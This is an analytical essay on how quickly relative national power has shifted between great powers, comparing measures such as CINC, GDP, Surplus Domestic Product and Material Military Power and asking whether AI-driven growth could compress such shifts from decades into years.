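# How Fast National Power Has Shifted, and How Fast AI Could Shift It

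## What is being compared, and why speed matters

Relative power is a state's capabilities compared with those of its rivals. Scholars of international relations have long treated changes in relative power as a cause of war, an idea that goes back to Thucydides, the historian of the war between Athens and Sparta. Relative power usually changes through uneven growth: one economy expands a little faster than another for a long time, and military strength follows. In the New Statesman (2023), the historian Paul Kennedy looks back on his 1987 book *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* and recalls a conversation Lenin had with a colleague in 1918. Lenin noted that Germany had been insignificant beside England half a century earlier, and asked whether it was conceivable that the relative strength of the powers would stay the same for another "ten or 20 years". He thought not. Even Lenin, who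 was arguing that nothing in world politics stays fixed, measured these changes in decades.

Artificial intelligence could shift national power much faster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes two paths that might follow artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. On the first, superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might develop slowly enough for states and societies to adapt. On the second, AI systems might speed up the research that produces their successors, and superintelligence might come so fast that one state gains a decisive advantage over its rivals. Much of what scholars know about shifts in power would then be based on slower ones.

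### The argument in four steps

1. In the past, relative power between great powers moved over decades.
2. AI might move it within years or months.
3. Some theories of international relations assume, openly or not, that power moves slowly.
4. So the predictions of those theories may not carry over to a world with advanced AI.

Testing whether power really took decades to shift requires measuring how fast economic and industrial power has moved, then checking the fastest shifts on record, since an average can hide exceptions. Exceptions might arise because economic growth is slow, but a government can sometimes change its country's position by a decision. Two cases in Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* illustrate this. The Japanese and German economies grew quickly relative to the American one in the 1980s, but neither country built a powerful military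 to match, and the United States never considered them security threats. Iran's economy is not gaining on America's, yet a decision to build nuclear weapons would transform Iran's position by making it safe from invasion.

The claim about AI is a conjecture, and testing it takes two steps: turning AI scenarios into rates of power change, and estimating the delay between AI capability and national power. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. The following decade would then bring a century's worth of progress, and submarines designed to stay hidden for their whole working lives would face sensors that nobody expected until long after the submarines had retired. But national power depends on more than scientific progress. Mitre (2025)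 told a US Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* that AGI might alter the global balance of power, and he tied that change to militaries gaining access to AGI and adopting it at scale. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025), Karl Mueller assumes that wide adoption by major economies and militaries would take more than a few years after AGI arrives. If he is right, AI would take years to shift national power, even where AI itself advances in months.

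The third step concerns the theories themselves, and it can only be tested one family of theories at a time. Predictions can fail in either direction, and faster change does not by itself make war likely. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. They judge the probability of such a war to be low in absolute terms, even assuming that rapid progress towards AGI continues. They think a state is more likely to start one to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

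### Great powers, parity and AGI

A great power is a state that the strongest state has to reckon with, but scholars disagree about how strong it must be. Lind (2024) collects several definitions. John Mearsheimer requires a great power to be able to put up a serious fight in an all-out conventional war against the most powerful state. Paul Kennedy requires it to hold its own against any other nation. Nuno Monteiro sets an even higher standard, requiring it to be able to sustain operations, unaided, in a region beyond its own at a level similar to the strongest state's. Mearsheimer's definition suits a comparison of speeds best because it leaves open how close to the strongest state a great power has to come.

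Lind took the states that historians count as great powers between 1820 and 1990 and, once a decade, compared each one's gross domestic product (GDP, the value of a country's yearly output) with that of the leading state. The median case was 27% of the leader's GDP, and the middle half of cases fell between 17% and 45%. The Soviet Union competed with the United States for decades, though its GDP never exceeded about 44% of American GDP.

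Parity is the point at which two rivals are equal on a chosen measure of power. Lind's figures make it hard to treat parity as the start of serious rivalry, since most great powers never came near it. It is still a convenient endpoint for comparing speeds, and one of the theories below gives it a special role. GDP is one possible measure of power. Another is CINC, an index that averages a state's share of the world total on six indicators. The choice between them can change whether and when two rivals reach parity.

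Relative power can be measured as a ratio between two states or as a share of a total, and the two are easy to confuse. If a state has 70 units of capability and its rival has 100, the ratio is 70%, but the weaker state's share of their combined total is 70/170, or about 41%. When the weaker state catches up, the ratio has risen by 30 percentage points and its share by about 9. If a historical shift is measured in shares and an AI forecast in ratios, part of the apparent acceleration comes from the difference in measures.

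AGI also needs a careful definition. Burdette and Demelash define it as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad spectrum of tasks, which is close to the sense given above. In the collection edited by Kreps and colleagues, each contributor could choose a definition. James Fearon uses the term for everything from current language models to superintelligence. Mueller includes the capacity for autonomous self-improvement, the feature that leads enthusiasts to forecast explosive growth soon after AGI. Mueller's definition therefore builds in a good part of the case for fast change. A test of speed needs a definition like Burdette and Demelash's, which leaves open how quickly change would follow.

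### Two formulas

Let A be the capabilities of a rising state and B those of its rival, on whatever measure. The growth differential is the growth rate of A minus the growth rate of B, in per cent a year. It is also the rate at which the ratio between them grows:

> growth rate of A/B = growth rate of A − growth rate of B

This follows from logarithms. The logarithm of A/B is the logarithm of A minus the logarithm of B, and the yearly change in a logarithm is a growth rate. Parity arrives when the ratio has grown from its starting value to 1, so:

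> time to parity = ln(B/A) ÷ growth differential

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If the rising state stands at 70% of its rival, B/A is 1/0.70 and its logarithm is 0.357. At a differential of 3% a year, parity takes 0.357/0.03, or about 12 years. At 30% a year it takes about 1.2 years, and the same tenfold reduction applies from any starting point.

| A/B at the start | 1% a year | 3% a year | 10% a year | 30% a year |
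|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27% (median great power in Lind's data) | 131 years | 44 years | 13 years | 4.4 years |
| 44% (Soviet Union at its peak) | 82 years | 27 years | 8.2 years | 2.7 years |
| 70% | 36 years | 12 years | 3.6 years | 1.2 years |
| 90% | 11 years | 3.5 years | 1.1 years | 4 months |

The same method works for any other endpoint. A state climbing from 10% of the leader to Lind's median of 27% has to multiply its ratio by 2.7, which takes 33 years at a differential of 3% and a little over 3 years at 30%.

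How fast power shifts between two countries depends on how much faster one grows than the other, and forecasts of AI-driven growth often leave this difference out. If AI raised growth to 30% a year in both countries, daily life would change dramatically, but the ratio of their power would stay the same. A forecast of shifting power therefore needs a reason why one side gains more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) offers one for the case where AI sets off a rapid expansion of industry. Authoritarian countries might reinvest more of their output, or care less about environmental rules, and so grow their industrial base faster than democracies. That would be enough to shift power, perhaps decisively. But the argument depends on savings rates and regulation as much as on AI, so someone who doubts that authoritarian governments would reinvest more could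 expect the industrial boom without expecting power to shift.

Dividing the gap by the growth differential understates the time to parity. For a 30-point gap and a 3% differential, it gives 10 years, which is too short because the 3% applies to the smaller state's current ratio, so the first year closes only about 2 points. Another mistake is using ordinary annual growth rates in the formula, which strictly requires continuous ones. This error is small at historical speeds. If the rising state grows by 5% a year and its rival by 2%, the true time to parity is 12.3 years, and the formula gives 11.9. With growth of 32% and 2%, the true time is 1.38 years and the formula gives 1.19, an error of about a seventh.

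The most serious mistake is to assume the differential will last. One year at a 30% differential raises a state from 70% of its rival's power to about 94%. If the differential then falls back to 3%, the state needs almost two more years to reach parity.

### Size, speed and belief

A power shift is a change in relative power over a stated period, and its size and speed are separate quantities. A state that climbs from 70% of its rival's power to 100% has made the same gain whether it took 12 years or 14 months. A differential of 30% is equally fast whether it lasts three months or a year, but in three months it carries the state only from 70% to about 75%. A slower shift can also reach parity sooner if the state starts closer to its rival. In the table, a state that starts at 90% with a differential of 3% reaches parity before one that starts at 27% with a differential of 30%.

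Theories of war do not always separate the size of a power shift from its speed. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, concludes that "large, rapid shifts" in the distribution of power can lead to war. His mathematical condition combines size and speed in a single number, the amount of power that shifts from one period to the next. In the example above, the first-year shift is about 2 points at the lower differential and 24 at the higher one. Krainin (2015) treats size and speed separately and shows that relatively slow shifts can also cause preventive war if they persist, sometimes only after a delay. A comparison based only on speed will therefore miss the slow, sustained shifts that have worried declining states in the past.

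A shift in capability is also different from a shift in what leaders believe. Around 1960 many Americans feared a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in long-range missiles that turned out not to exist. Beliefs can change much faster than a country can build factories or armies. If a government estimates its rival's strength at 70% of its own and raises the estimate to 90% after a new intelligence report, the rival's perceived power has risen 20 points in a day without any change in its actual power.

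Expectations about the future leave even more room for disagreement. Two advisers may agree that the rival stands at 70% today, but if one expects a differential of 3% and the other 30%, the first will think the government has 12 years and the second 14 months. Current evidence may not settle which of them is right. Rendall and colleagues suspect that AI will make such disagreements common, because nobody can count AI capability as they count planes or missiles, and existing assessments of it are imprecise.

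Mueller goes further, arguing that the actual rate of progress towards AGI matters less for deterrence and stability than what decision-makers believe and expect about it. Pruet and colleagues similarly argue that a government that believes it still has time to respond to a disruption has less reason to strike first, which makes the belief stabilising. Both points seem right for decisions to start a war. They are less convincing for how a war ends, because a government that has misjudged the ratio still has to fight with the forces it has. Analysts therefore need evidence about leaders' beliefs to predict when they will attack, and about capabilities to predict who would win.

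### The theories to be tested

A theory can depend on slow change in two ways. Its mechanism may need time: an alliance takes months or years to negotiate, and an army takes longer to build. Or the mechanism may have no clock in it, while all the evidence for it comes from cases where power moved by a few per cent a year. Faster change could break a theory of the first sort. It would leave one of the second sort untested, which is a weaker complaint. Four families of theory are at issue:

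- Bargaining theory treats war as the failure of a deal that both sides would have preferred to fighting, for instance because a rising state cannot bind itself to keep today's terms once it is stronger (the commitment problem).
- Power transition theory, in the summary by E-International Relations, puts the risk of war at its highest when a dissatisfied rising state has reached parity with the declining dominant power or overtaken it, while power cycle theory looks to the turning points in a state's long rise and decline.
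- Balance-of-power theorists expect parity to favour peace and a preponderance of power to invite war, as *The Balance of Power and War* explains, and institutional theorists add the organisations and rules through which, in the account of Lynch (2025), in *Historical Insights Into Great Power Competition*, great powers also compete for standing.
- Nuclear deterrence theory rests on the secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack, which can protect a state from conquest even by a rival with a far larger economy and army.

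## Choosing a measure of national power

The choice of measure can shift by decades the date when one country overtakes another. China passed the United States in 1995 on one widely used index, but by 2022 it had reached only 39% of the American level on another. The first index gives more weight to latent power, while the second counts existing weapons. Latent power means the economic and human resources that a state could turn into military force but has not.

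### How CINC works

CINC, the Composite Index of National Capability, comes from the Correlates of War Project, an academic effort to collect data on states and their wars. The latest edition, which the Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* describes, covers 1816 to 2022. It has six indicators: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017) gives the calculation in three steps:

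1. For each indicator, add up every state's value for the year to get a world total.
2. Divide the state's own value by that total. A state with 300,000 soldiers in a world with 20 million has a share of 0.015.
3. Average the state's six shares, giving each the same weight.

If a state's six shares are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.076, they add up to 0.186 and average 0.031, so the state has 3.1% of the world's capabilities. The largest share supplies about 41% of that score. Among real countries, China makes about half the world's steel, which alone adds roughly 8 percentage points to its CINC score. Three of the six indicators also count people (residents, city dwellers and soldiers), which favours populous countries such as China.

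The project chose these indicators because they are among the few statistics that meant roughly the same thing in 1816 as they do now. It left out geography, the quality of political institutions and the competence of military leaders. It also distinguished material capabilities from power itself, which it defined as the ability to exercise and resist influence. Fisunoglu, Kang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Assessing the Power of Nations* that CINC grossly exaggerated the Soviet Union's strength before 1990, because the Soviet government put so much of a smaller economy into its armed forces.

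Several of CINC's faults can distort measurements of how fast power shifts. An early release listed Russia with 15.2 million soldiers in 2000 instead of about 1 million. That typing error raised Russia's score from 0.05 to 0.11, so the country would have appeared to lose about half its power between 2000 and 2001. A change of definition can also create a false shift, and is harder to notice. The urban indicator counts people in cities of at least 100,000 through 2001, and in cities of at least 300,000 from 2002. The Correlates of War Project warns that this change alone may make values jump between the two years.

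Gaps in the data can also produce false shifts, because the index averages whichever indicators are available. If the figure behind the 0.076 in the example were missing for a year, the state's score would fall from 0.031 to 0.022, then recover the next year. About a sixth of the entries lack at least one indicator.

Other features of the data hide real shifts. The compilers often filled in missing years by drawing a straight line between known values, which makes a sudden change look gradual. The index also has only one value per year, so it cannot show a shift that takes months. For example, the compilers counted soldiers on 1 January, so an army that a state raised in March and disbanded in November does not appear.

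### Economic measures

GDP is simpler than CINC, and estimates of it go back much further, but there are two common ways to compare it between countries. One converts output into dollars at market exchange rates. The other adjusts for purchasing power, valuing a haircut or a tonne of cement at the same price everywhere, which raises the figures for countries with low prices. The adjustment makes sense for soldiers' pay and domestically built ships, but much less for imported chips.

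A larger problem is that a poor, populous country needs most of its output to feed and house its people. China had a far bigger economy than Britain when the First Opium War began in 1839, but it lost the war. Two newer measures are meant to correct for this.

Therese Anders, Christopher Fariss and Jonathan Markowitz proposed Surplus Domestic Product (SDP) in 2020. SDP is GDP minus the minimum needed to keep the population alive, which is usually set at $3 per person per day, or $1,095 a year. *The Balance of Power and War* quotes their phrase for this minimum, "bread before guns or butter". In 2018, the political scientist Michael Beckley had proposed a cruder adjustment, multiplying GDP by GDP per person. GDP per person is a proxy for efficiency, so if two countries have the same GDP, the one with the higher GDP per person scores higher.

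Suppose two countries each have a GDP of $1 trillion. The poorer one has 500 million people, who produce $2,000 each, and the richer one has 50 million, who produce $20,000 each. Measured by GDP, they are equally powerful. Subsistence uses about $548 billion of the poorer country's GDP and $55 billion of the richer one's, leaving surpluses of $452 billion and $945 billion. The poorer country therefore has 48% of the richer one's power measured by SDP, and 10% by Beckley's measure.

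The corrections change the speed of a shift as well as its starting point. If the poorer country's output grows by 5% and its population stays the same, its surplus per head rises 11%, from $905 to $1,005. The same 5% growth in the richer country raises its surplus by only 5.3%. Measured by SDP, equal economic growth therefore shifts power towards the poorer country.

Beckley's measure, GDP times GDP per head, equals GDP squared divided by population, so its growth rate is twice that of GDP, minus the growth rate of the population. With steady populations, a growth differential of 3% a year in GDP becomes 6% on Beckley's measure, but parity does not necessarily come sooner. Suppose a rising state has 70% of its rival's GDP. If the two populations are equal, its ratio on Beckley's measure is 49%, and parity takes 12 years on both measures. If the rising state has four times as many people,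 its ratio on Beckley's measure starts at about 12%, and parity takes 35 years, compared with 12 years on GDP.

Fisunoglu and colleagues doubt that poverty limits military power as much as SDP implies. They point to North Vietnam, which was much poorer than South Vietnam but mobilised its people more effectively. They prefer to multiply GDP by an index of political capacity, which combines life expectancy with how close a government comes to collecting the most tax it feasibly could. This measure can show power shifts that have little to do with production. They attribute part of China's recent gain on the United States to a decline in the American index that accelerated after 2010.

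### Counting weapons

Souva (2023), in *Material military power*, argues that measures of latent power take too little account of major weapons, and builds an index mainly out of them. As Mandle (2025), in *Modelski’s Long Cycle Revisited*, describes it, Material Military Power averages a state's world share in four areas:

- naval tonnage
- combat aircraft, with newer generations counting for more
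- armoured vehicles
- ballistic missiles and nuclear weapons

Military spending is a poor substitute for a count of heavy equipment. The Modern War Institute's *How do you actually measure military capability* presents a separate index of such equipment. By that index, Russia had 9.1% of the world's military capabilities in 2015 but accounted for 4% of military spending, while Saudi Arabia had about 1% of the capabilities but accounted for more than 5% of the spending.

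Counts of weapons also miss a lot. In 2022 Russia had 6.6% of the world's Material Military Power and Ukraine had 0.04%, a ratio of 165 to 1, yet Ukraine stopped the Russian advance on Kyiv that spring. The index leaves out morale, and it counts weapons and money from allies only once they show up in a country's own inventory.

### When did China overtake the United States?

The answer depends almost entirely on the measure.

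| Measure | Date when China passed the United States | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| CINC | 1995 | Fisunoglu and colleagues |
| GDP, adjusted for purchasing power | About 2015 | Fisunoglu and colleagues |
| Surplus Domestic Product | Similar to adjusted GDP | Fisunoglu and colleagues |
| GDP times political capacity | Close to parity around 2019 | Fisunoglu and colleagues |
| GDP at market exchange rates | Not yet | Fisunoglu and colleagues |
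| GDP times GDP per head (Beckley) | Not yet; China's GDP would have to be about twice America's | Calculated from populations of 1.4 billion and 340 million |
| Material Military Power | Not yet; China was at 39% of the American level in 2022 | Calculated from shares in Mandle |

Even the CINC date for China overtaking the United States is somewhat uncertain. Mandle also gives 1995 as the earliest year in which China was ahead, but has the two countries almost level in 2002, at 15.4% and 15.3% of the world total. The gap then widened, and by 2016 China had 23.1% and the United States 13.3%.

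The formula from the previous section converts these shares into growth differentials. On CINC, the ratio of China to the United States rose from 1.01 to 1.74 in 14 years, a differential of 3.9% a year. On Material Military Power, China rose from 5.5% of the world total in 2000 to 7.6% in 2022, while the United States fell from 21.3% to 19.6%. The ratio therefore rose from 0.26 to 0.39, a differential of 1.8% a year. If that rate continued, China would reach parity in the early 2070s, nearly 80 years after it reached parity on CINC.

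Published rates of change need checking against the shares they were calculated from. Mandle reports that China's CINC share rose by about 0.05% a year, but his figures for 2002 and 2016 imply more than half a percentage point a year, roughly ten times as much. A tenfold error could cancel out most of the difference between a historical shift and a fast AI scenario.

A growing gap in dollars can also hide a shrinking relative lead. Between 2000 and 2016, American military spending per soldier rose from about $222,000 to $438,000, and China's rose from about $15,000 to $62,000. Mandle describes the United States as widening the gap, which is true in dollars, but the ratio of American to Chinese spending per soldier fell from 15 to 7. By the definition of relative power used here, China was catching up at almost 5% a year.

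Fisunoglu and colleagues reject CINC's date of 1995 for China overtaking the United States because few people would accept it. They are probably right about 1995, but agreement with common opinion is a weak test of a measure, because common opinion may be wrong. They were also defending a measure of their own. A more informative test is whether the countries a measure ranks as stronger win actual conflicts.

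### Predicting who wins

Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested the standard way of using CINC, which is to divide one side's score by the two sides' combined score. Researchers call the result the capability ratio, although in the terms used here it is a share. It was barely better than random guessing at predicting the outcomes of militarised disputes, which are confrontations where states threaten, display or use force. Carroll and Kenkel then used machine learning to find a better way of combining the same underlying data, and the resulting Dispute Outcome Expectations score predicted outcomes about ten times better.

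The raw figures on soldiers, steel and energy therefore contain useful information, but the simple formula loses most of it. The result does not show that CINC is useless for wars. Most militarised disputes never become wars, and a state that expects to lose a confrontation may avoid it or give way early, so the disputes that occur are disproportionately ones that strength had not already settled. The Correlates of War Project also never designed the index to predict success in diplomacy, crises or war.

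Souva instead tested how often each measure identified the winner of wars between pairs of states from 1865 to 1945. Random guessing would be right about half the time. According to Mandle, Material Military Power was right in 80% of cases, military spending in 75%, naval tonnage in 71%, and net resources, the idea behind Beckley's measure, in 69%.

Counting weapons seems to help, though perhaps not by much. In a set of 50 wars, the nine-point gap between Material Military Power and naval tonnage would amount to four or five wars. The period also ends just as nuclear weapons appear, so the test provides almost no evidence about the index's nuclear component, which matters most between today's great powers. The test also favors measures of force that existed when the fighting started. A measure of latent power might do worse on short wars but better on long ones, because factories then have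 time to replace the weapons both sides started with.

The machine-learning score is particularly weak at accounting for AI. It was fitted to past disputes, which show how much soldiers or steel contributed to winning but cannot show how much a large advantage in AI would contribute.

### What these measures miss about AI

None of these measures directly counts computing capacity, the quality of a country's AI models or the software that connects those models to useful work. AI affects them only indirectly. On CINC, a new data centre counts mainly as energy consumption. If building data centres raised the example state's energy share from 0.030 to 0.033, its score would rise from 0.031 to 0.0315. Chips that did the same work on less electricity would lower the score, and a better model running on the same chips would leave it unchanged.

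GDP includes spending on data centres but subtracts the value of imported chips, and it captures AI's benefits only once they increase measured output. Material Military Power gives more weight to newer generations of aircraft, but two otherwise identical aircraft score the same even if one has much better software. A country could therefore gain a large AI lead (the time by which its AI capability is ahead of another country's) while its measured power hardly changes.

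AI capability may take years to affect an economy or an army, and a measure of present strength should leave it out until it does. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the United States has more than five million specialised AI chips, which could produce in a single day several times as much text as all the books ever written. They also wrote in February 2026 that AI output on that scale had not yet changed the foundations of national power, either because the models were not capable enough or because nobody had found the right way to use them.

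Pruet and colleagues propose two metrics to track computing itself, but give no values for either. National Inference Compute would measure the sustained rate at which a country can deliver useful output from AI models at a given quality. (Inference is the running of a trained model, and its output is usually counted in tokens, which are short pieces of text.) Compute Mobilization Latency would measure how long it takes, after a government decides to use computing for a national purpose, to get that capacity running. They include the second metric because a country might have far more computing than its rival, spread across private companies, and be unable to redirect it quickly enough to matter in a crisis.

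An invented example shows how the two would work together. Country A can deliver 100 units of AI output a day and country B can deliver 40, so B's ratio is 40%. If A needs a year to redirect its computing and B needs a month, then in a three-month crisis B can redirect its 40 units a day in time, while A can add nothing to what its government already uses. The ratio also depends on the quality standard. If only A's best models meet a stricter standard, and they can deliver 20 units a day, B's ratio falls from 40% to zero even though both countries have the same number of chips as before.

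Both metrics would face practical problems. An American company's data centre in another country could count towards either country's total, and a government could hide its best models. Neither metric has a historical series, so neither can show whether an AI-driven shift is faster than the rise of Germany or China.

The hardest problem is converting computing into power. Pruet and colleagues ask whether a country with ten times its adversary's AI computing would make scientific discoveries at a decisively faster pace, and leave the question open. They also point out that a country could weaken itself by overinvesting in AI. A small deficit in computing means a small disadvantage if the benefits of AI increase smoothly with computing, but it could mean a large one if they come in jumps. One of their examples is military planning against an opponent who sets traps, which are moves that look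 good until their consequences appear many steps later. If a trap becomes visible only at the twelfth step, a planning system that reliably looks 13 steps ahead avoids it and one that looks 11 steps ahead does not, which could decide a battle.

### Matching the measure to the question

The choice of measure should depend on how long the states have to turn resources into force. If war might begin next month, weapons in service are the best starting point, and Material Military Power is a better measure than GDP, though still only a rough guide. *Deficiency of Disparity*, which draws on conflicts including the Russo-Japanese War and the war in Ukraine, attributes their outcomes largely to doctrine, readiness, geopolitical constraints and the ability to project power, factors that broad measures leave out.

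If the states would have several years to mobilise, economic resources matter more. GDP works well for comparing two countries with similar incomes. When one is much poorer, SDP or Beckley's measure gives a useful second estimate. If that estimate differs greatly from GDP, the result depends on how much of its output the poorer country could spare. For AI capability, something like National Inference Compute is the natural choice, though a country with twice the compute doesn't necessarily have twice the power.

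Comparing the speed of past power shifts with AI scenarios requires a measure that covers both. GDP is the most practical, since historians have estimated it for past centuries and economists express many AI forecasts as growth in output. CINC is a useful check on the historical comparisons because it includes armed forces and heavy industry. But China's growth of 3.9% a year on CINC partly reflects steel production and urban population, so it is not comparable with a forecast of AI-driven GDP growth.

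## Measuring how fast economic and industrial power has moved

Over the past two centuries, a rising great power has typically gained on its main rival by 1% to 5% a year. A state with half its rival's power would need 69 years to reach parity at 1% a year and 14 years at 5%.

The table below gives the main peacetime cases, with shares as percentages of the world total. Each growth differential is the change in the logarithm of the ratio between the two states, divided by the number of years.

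| Rising state and rival | Measure and years | Rising state's share | Rival's share | Rising state's gain, points a year | Growth differential, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and France | Manufacturing, 1800–1860 | 4.3 → 19.9 | 4.2 → 7.9 | 0.26 | 1.5 |
| Britain and China | Manufacturing, 1800–1860 | 4.3 → 19.9 | 33.3 → 19.7 | 0.26 | 3.4 |
| United States and Britain | Manufacturing, 1880–1913 | 14.7 → 32.0 | 22.9 → 13.6 | 0.52 | 3.9 |
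| United States and Britain | GDP, 1870–1913 | 8.9 → 18.9 | 9.0 → 8.2 | 0.23 | 2.0 |
| Germany and Britain | Manufacturing, 1880–1913 | 8.5 → 14.8 | 22.9 → 13.6 | 0.19 | 3.3 |
| Germany and Britain | GDP, 1870–1913 | 6.5 → 8.7 | 9.0 → 8.2 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Germany and Britain | CINC, 1900–1914 | 13.2 → 15.8 | 17.8 → 13.8 | 0.19 | 3.1 |
| Soviet Union and United States | Manufacturing, 1928–1938 | 5.3 → 9.0 | 39.3 → 31.4 | 0.37 | 7.5 |
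| Japan and United States | GDP, 1950–1973 | 3.0 → 7.8 | 27.3 → 22.1 | 0.21 | 5.1 |
| China and United States | GDP, 1978–2003 | 4.9 → 15.1 | 21.6 → 20.6 | 0.41 | 4.7 |

The manufacturing shares are estimates by the economic historian Paul Bairoch, which Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* tabulates up to 1900. The GDP shares are Angus Maddison's, adjusted for purchasing power, and the CINC shares come from Mandle. Two of the periods include some wartime, since Britain was fighting Napoleon until 1815 and the CINC comparison ends in the first year of the First World War.

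The cases rank differently in the last two columns. The United States gained the most share per year, but the Soviet Union had the highest growth differential. A small state has to grow much faster than a large one to add half a percentage point to its share of world output.

Later risers also tended to move faster. Crafts (2014) points out that industrialising Britain had limited growth potential by twentieth-century standards, because its education and science were still primitive and it had little technology to import from abroad. Followers had more to copy, and according to *British Economic Growth and Development*, they were bound to grow faster than Britain after 1870 while they caught up. Japan in 1950 and China in 1978 were further behind the leader and had even more to copy.

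If that explanation is right, a differential of 5% applies to countries well behind the leader and should fall as they get closer. Japan's differential did fall. Its GDP was about 35% of America's in 1973, and another 20 years at the same differential would have brought parity in the early 1990s. But *The Rise and Decline of U.S. Hegemony In Evolutionary Perspective* (Chase-Dunn and Zhai, 2025) describes how Japan's share of world GDP levelled off after 1972 and began to fall in 1992.

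The Soviet differential is the highest in the table, but much of it was due to the Depression in the United States. On Maddison's estimates, Soviet GDP rose from 29% of the American level in 1928 to 51% in 1938, a differential of 5.5% a year. American GDP was almost the same in both years, so nearly all Soviet growth counted toward the differential. If the American economy had grown by 3% a year, the differential would have been about 2.5%.

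### Britain's share of world output

Britain's share of world manufacturing rose twelvefold between 1750 and 1880, from 1.9% to 22.9%. Its share of world GDP only roughly tripled, from 2.9% in 1700 to 9.0% in 1870, by Maddison's estimates. Manufacturing was only part of the economy, so a largely agrarian country such as China could lose most of its share of manufacturing and still produce a large part of the world's output.

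Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives a much larger figure, an eightfold rise in Britain's share of world GDP during the Industrial Revolution. Maddison's estimates show an eightfold rise only if it is measured from around 1500, when Britain had 1.1% of world GDP. The rise then takes about 370 years, which means Britain's GDP grew roughly 0.6% a year faster than world GDP.

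The dates matter because Forethought uses the British case as a precedent for AI, suggesting that a similar increase would take the United States from about 25% of world GDP to about 70%. (The eightfold increase must apply to the ratio of US GDP to the rest of the world's, since eight times 25% is 200%. That ratio would rise from 25:75 to 200:75, giving the United States 73%.) Britain's rise is a reasonable precedent for a shift of this size, but it doesn't support the idea that one could happen in a decade.

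A misplaced figure can also distort estimates of Britain's later decline. Mandle credits Britain with 53.2% of global manufacturing at its height, but Macmillan's table gives that as the share for all of Europe in 1860, when Britain had 19.9%. Britain's share fell by 0.7% a year up to 1913 if the starting point is 19.9%, compared with 2.6% a year if it is 53.2%.

### Germany and Britain, worked in full

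The calculation for Germany and Britain on CINC has four steps:

1. In 1900 Germany had 13.2% of world capabilities and Britain 17.8%, a ratio of 0.742.
2. In 1914 Germany had 15.8% and Britain 13.8%, a ratio of 1.145.
3. The logarithm of 1.145/0.742 is 0.434.
4. Dividing by 14 years gives a growth differential of 3.1% a year.

More than half of that came from the fall in Britain's share, which shrank by 1.8% a year while Germany's grew by 1.3%. British industry was still expanding, but others grew faster. In the Modern History Sourcebook's indices of industrial production, British output rose from 70.5 in 1885–94 to 100 in 1905–13, while German output rose from 45.3 to 100.

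The ratio also rose unevenly over the 14 years. At the average rate of 3.1% a year, Germany would have reached parity in 1909, but Mandle dates the crossing to between 1904 and 1905. The ratio must therefore have risen by about 6.6% a year until then and by about 1.4% a year afterwards. One likely reason is that Britain was fighting the Boer War in 1900. CINC counts soldiers and military spending, so the war probably inflated Britain's share at the start of the period, and the share then fell when the war ended.

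The final year has a similar problem, because mobilisation in 1914 raised both countries' capabilities and could have shifted the ratio between them in either direction. A calculation covering only the years between the Boer War and the First World War would be cleaner. Starting before the Boer War, in 1885, when Germany had 11.4% and Britain 21.6%, lowers the differential to 2.7%.

Revised data could change the rate too. Mandle used version 6.0 of the CINC data, which version 7.0 has since replaced, so a precise rate would require recalculating from the new scores. Past revisions have mostly been small. When the Correlates of War Project rebuilt its energy series for version 3.0, the new CINC scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the old ones. But if each of the four shares were wrong by even half a point, the differential could be as low as 2.1% or as high as 4.1%.

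The choice of measure makes a bigger difference:

| Measure | Years | Germany's growth differential over Britain, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 1870–1913 | 0.9 |
| Industrial production indices | 1865–74 to 1905–13 | 1.8 |
| Material Military Power | 1885–1914 | 2.4 |
| Naval tonnage | 1885–1914 | 2.8 |
| CINC | 1900–1914 | 3.1 |
| Share of world manufacturing | 1880–1913 | 3.3 |

A state with 70% of its rival's power needs 40 years to reach parity at the lowest of these rates and 11 at the highest. Germany's GDP grew so little faster than Britain's that Britain's slowdown can account for the difference. Works in Progress' *The decline and fall of Britain* reports that British GDP per head grew by about 2% a year for two decades, then by little more than 1% from 1873 to 1899 and 0.84% from 1899 to 1914. If Britain had kept growing at 2%, Germany would not have gained on it in GDP.

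Germany's lead in manufacturing also doesn't mean that it manufactured more efficiently. According to *British Economic Growth and Development*, Germany and the United States overtook Britain mainly because workers left agriculture and because services changed. Their manufacturing productivity relative to Britain's contributed less.

Sources can disagree even when they measure much the same thing. For 1913, the Modern History Sourcebook gives Germany 17.7% of world industrial production and Britain 14.0%, while Bairoch gives them 14.8% and 13.6% of world manufacturing. Combining Bairoch's figures for 1880 with the Sourcebook's for 1913 would raise the differential from 3.3% to 3.7%, entirely because of the switch in sources.

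The United States gained on Britain faster than Germany did because its population grew faster. Between 1880 and 1913, Bairoch's index of industrialisation per head, reproduced by Macmillan, rose from 25 to 85 in Germany, from 38 to 126 in the United States and from 87 to 115 in Britain. Per head, Germany gained on Britain by 2.9% a year and the United States by 2.8%. Faster population growth added about 0.4 percentage points a year to Germany's gain and 1.1 to America's.

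Yet Britain grew friendlier with the United States and more suspicious of Germany. In ChinaTalk's *Paul Kennedy on Great Powers*, Kennedy attributes this to distance, a common language and political ideology, among other things. So the speed of a shift was only part of what worried British leaders.

### Did China rise faster than Germany?

Mandle compared the two challengers by fitting a straight line to each country's yearly figures on four measures. The figures cover Germany and Britain from 1885 to 1914, and China and the United States since 2000. The slope of the line is the average yearly change. Because every year affects the line, this method depends less on the first and last years than calculating the change from those two years alone.

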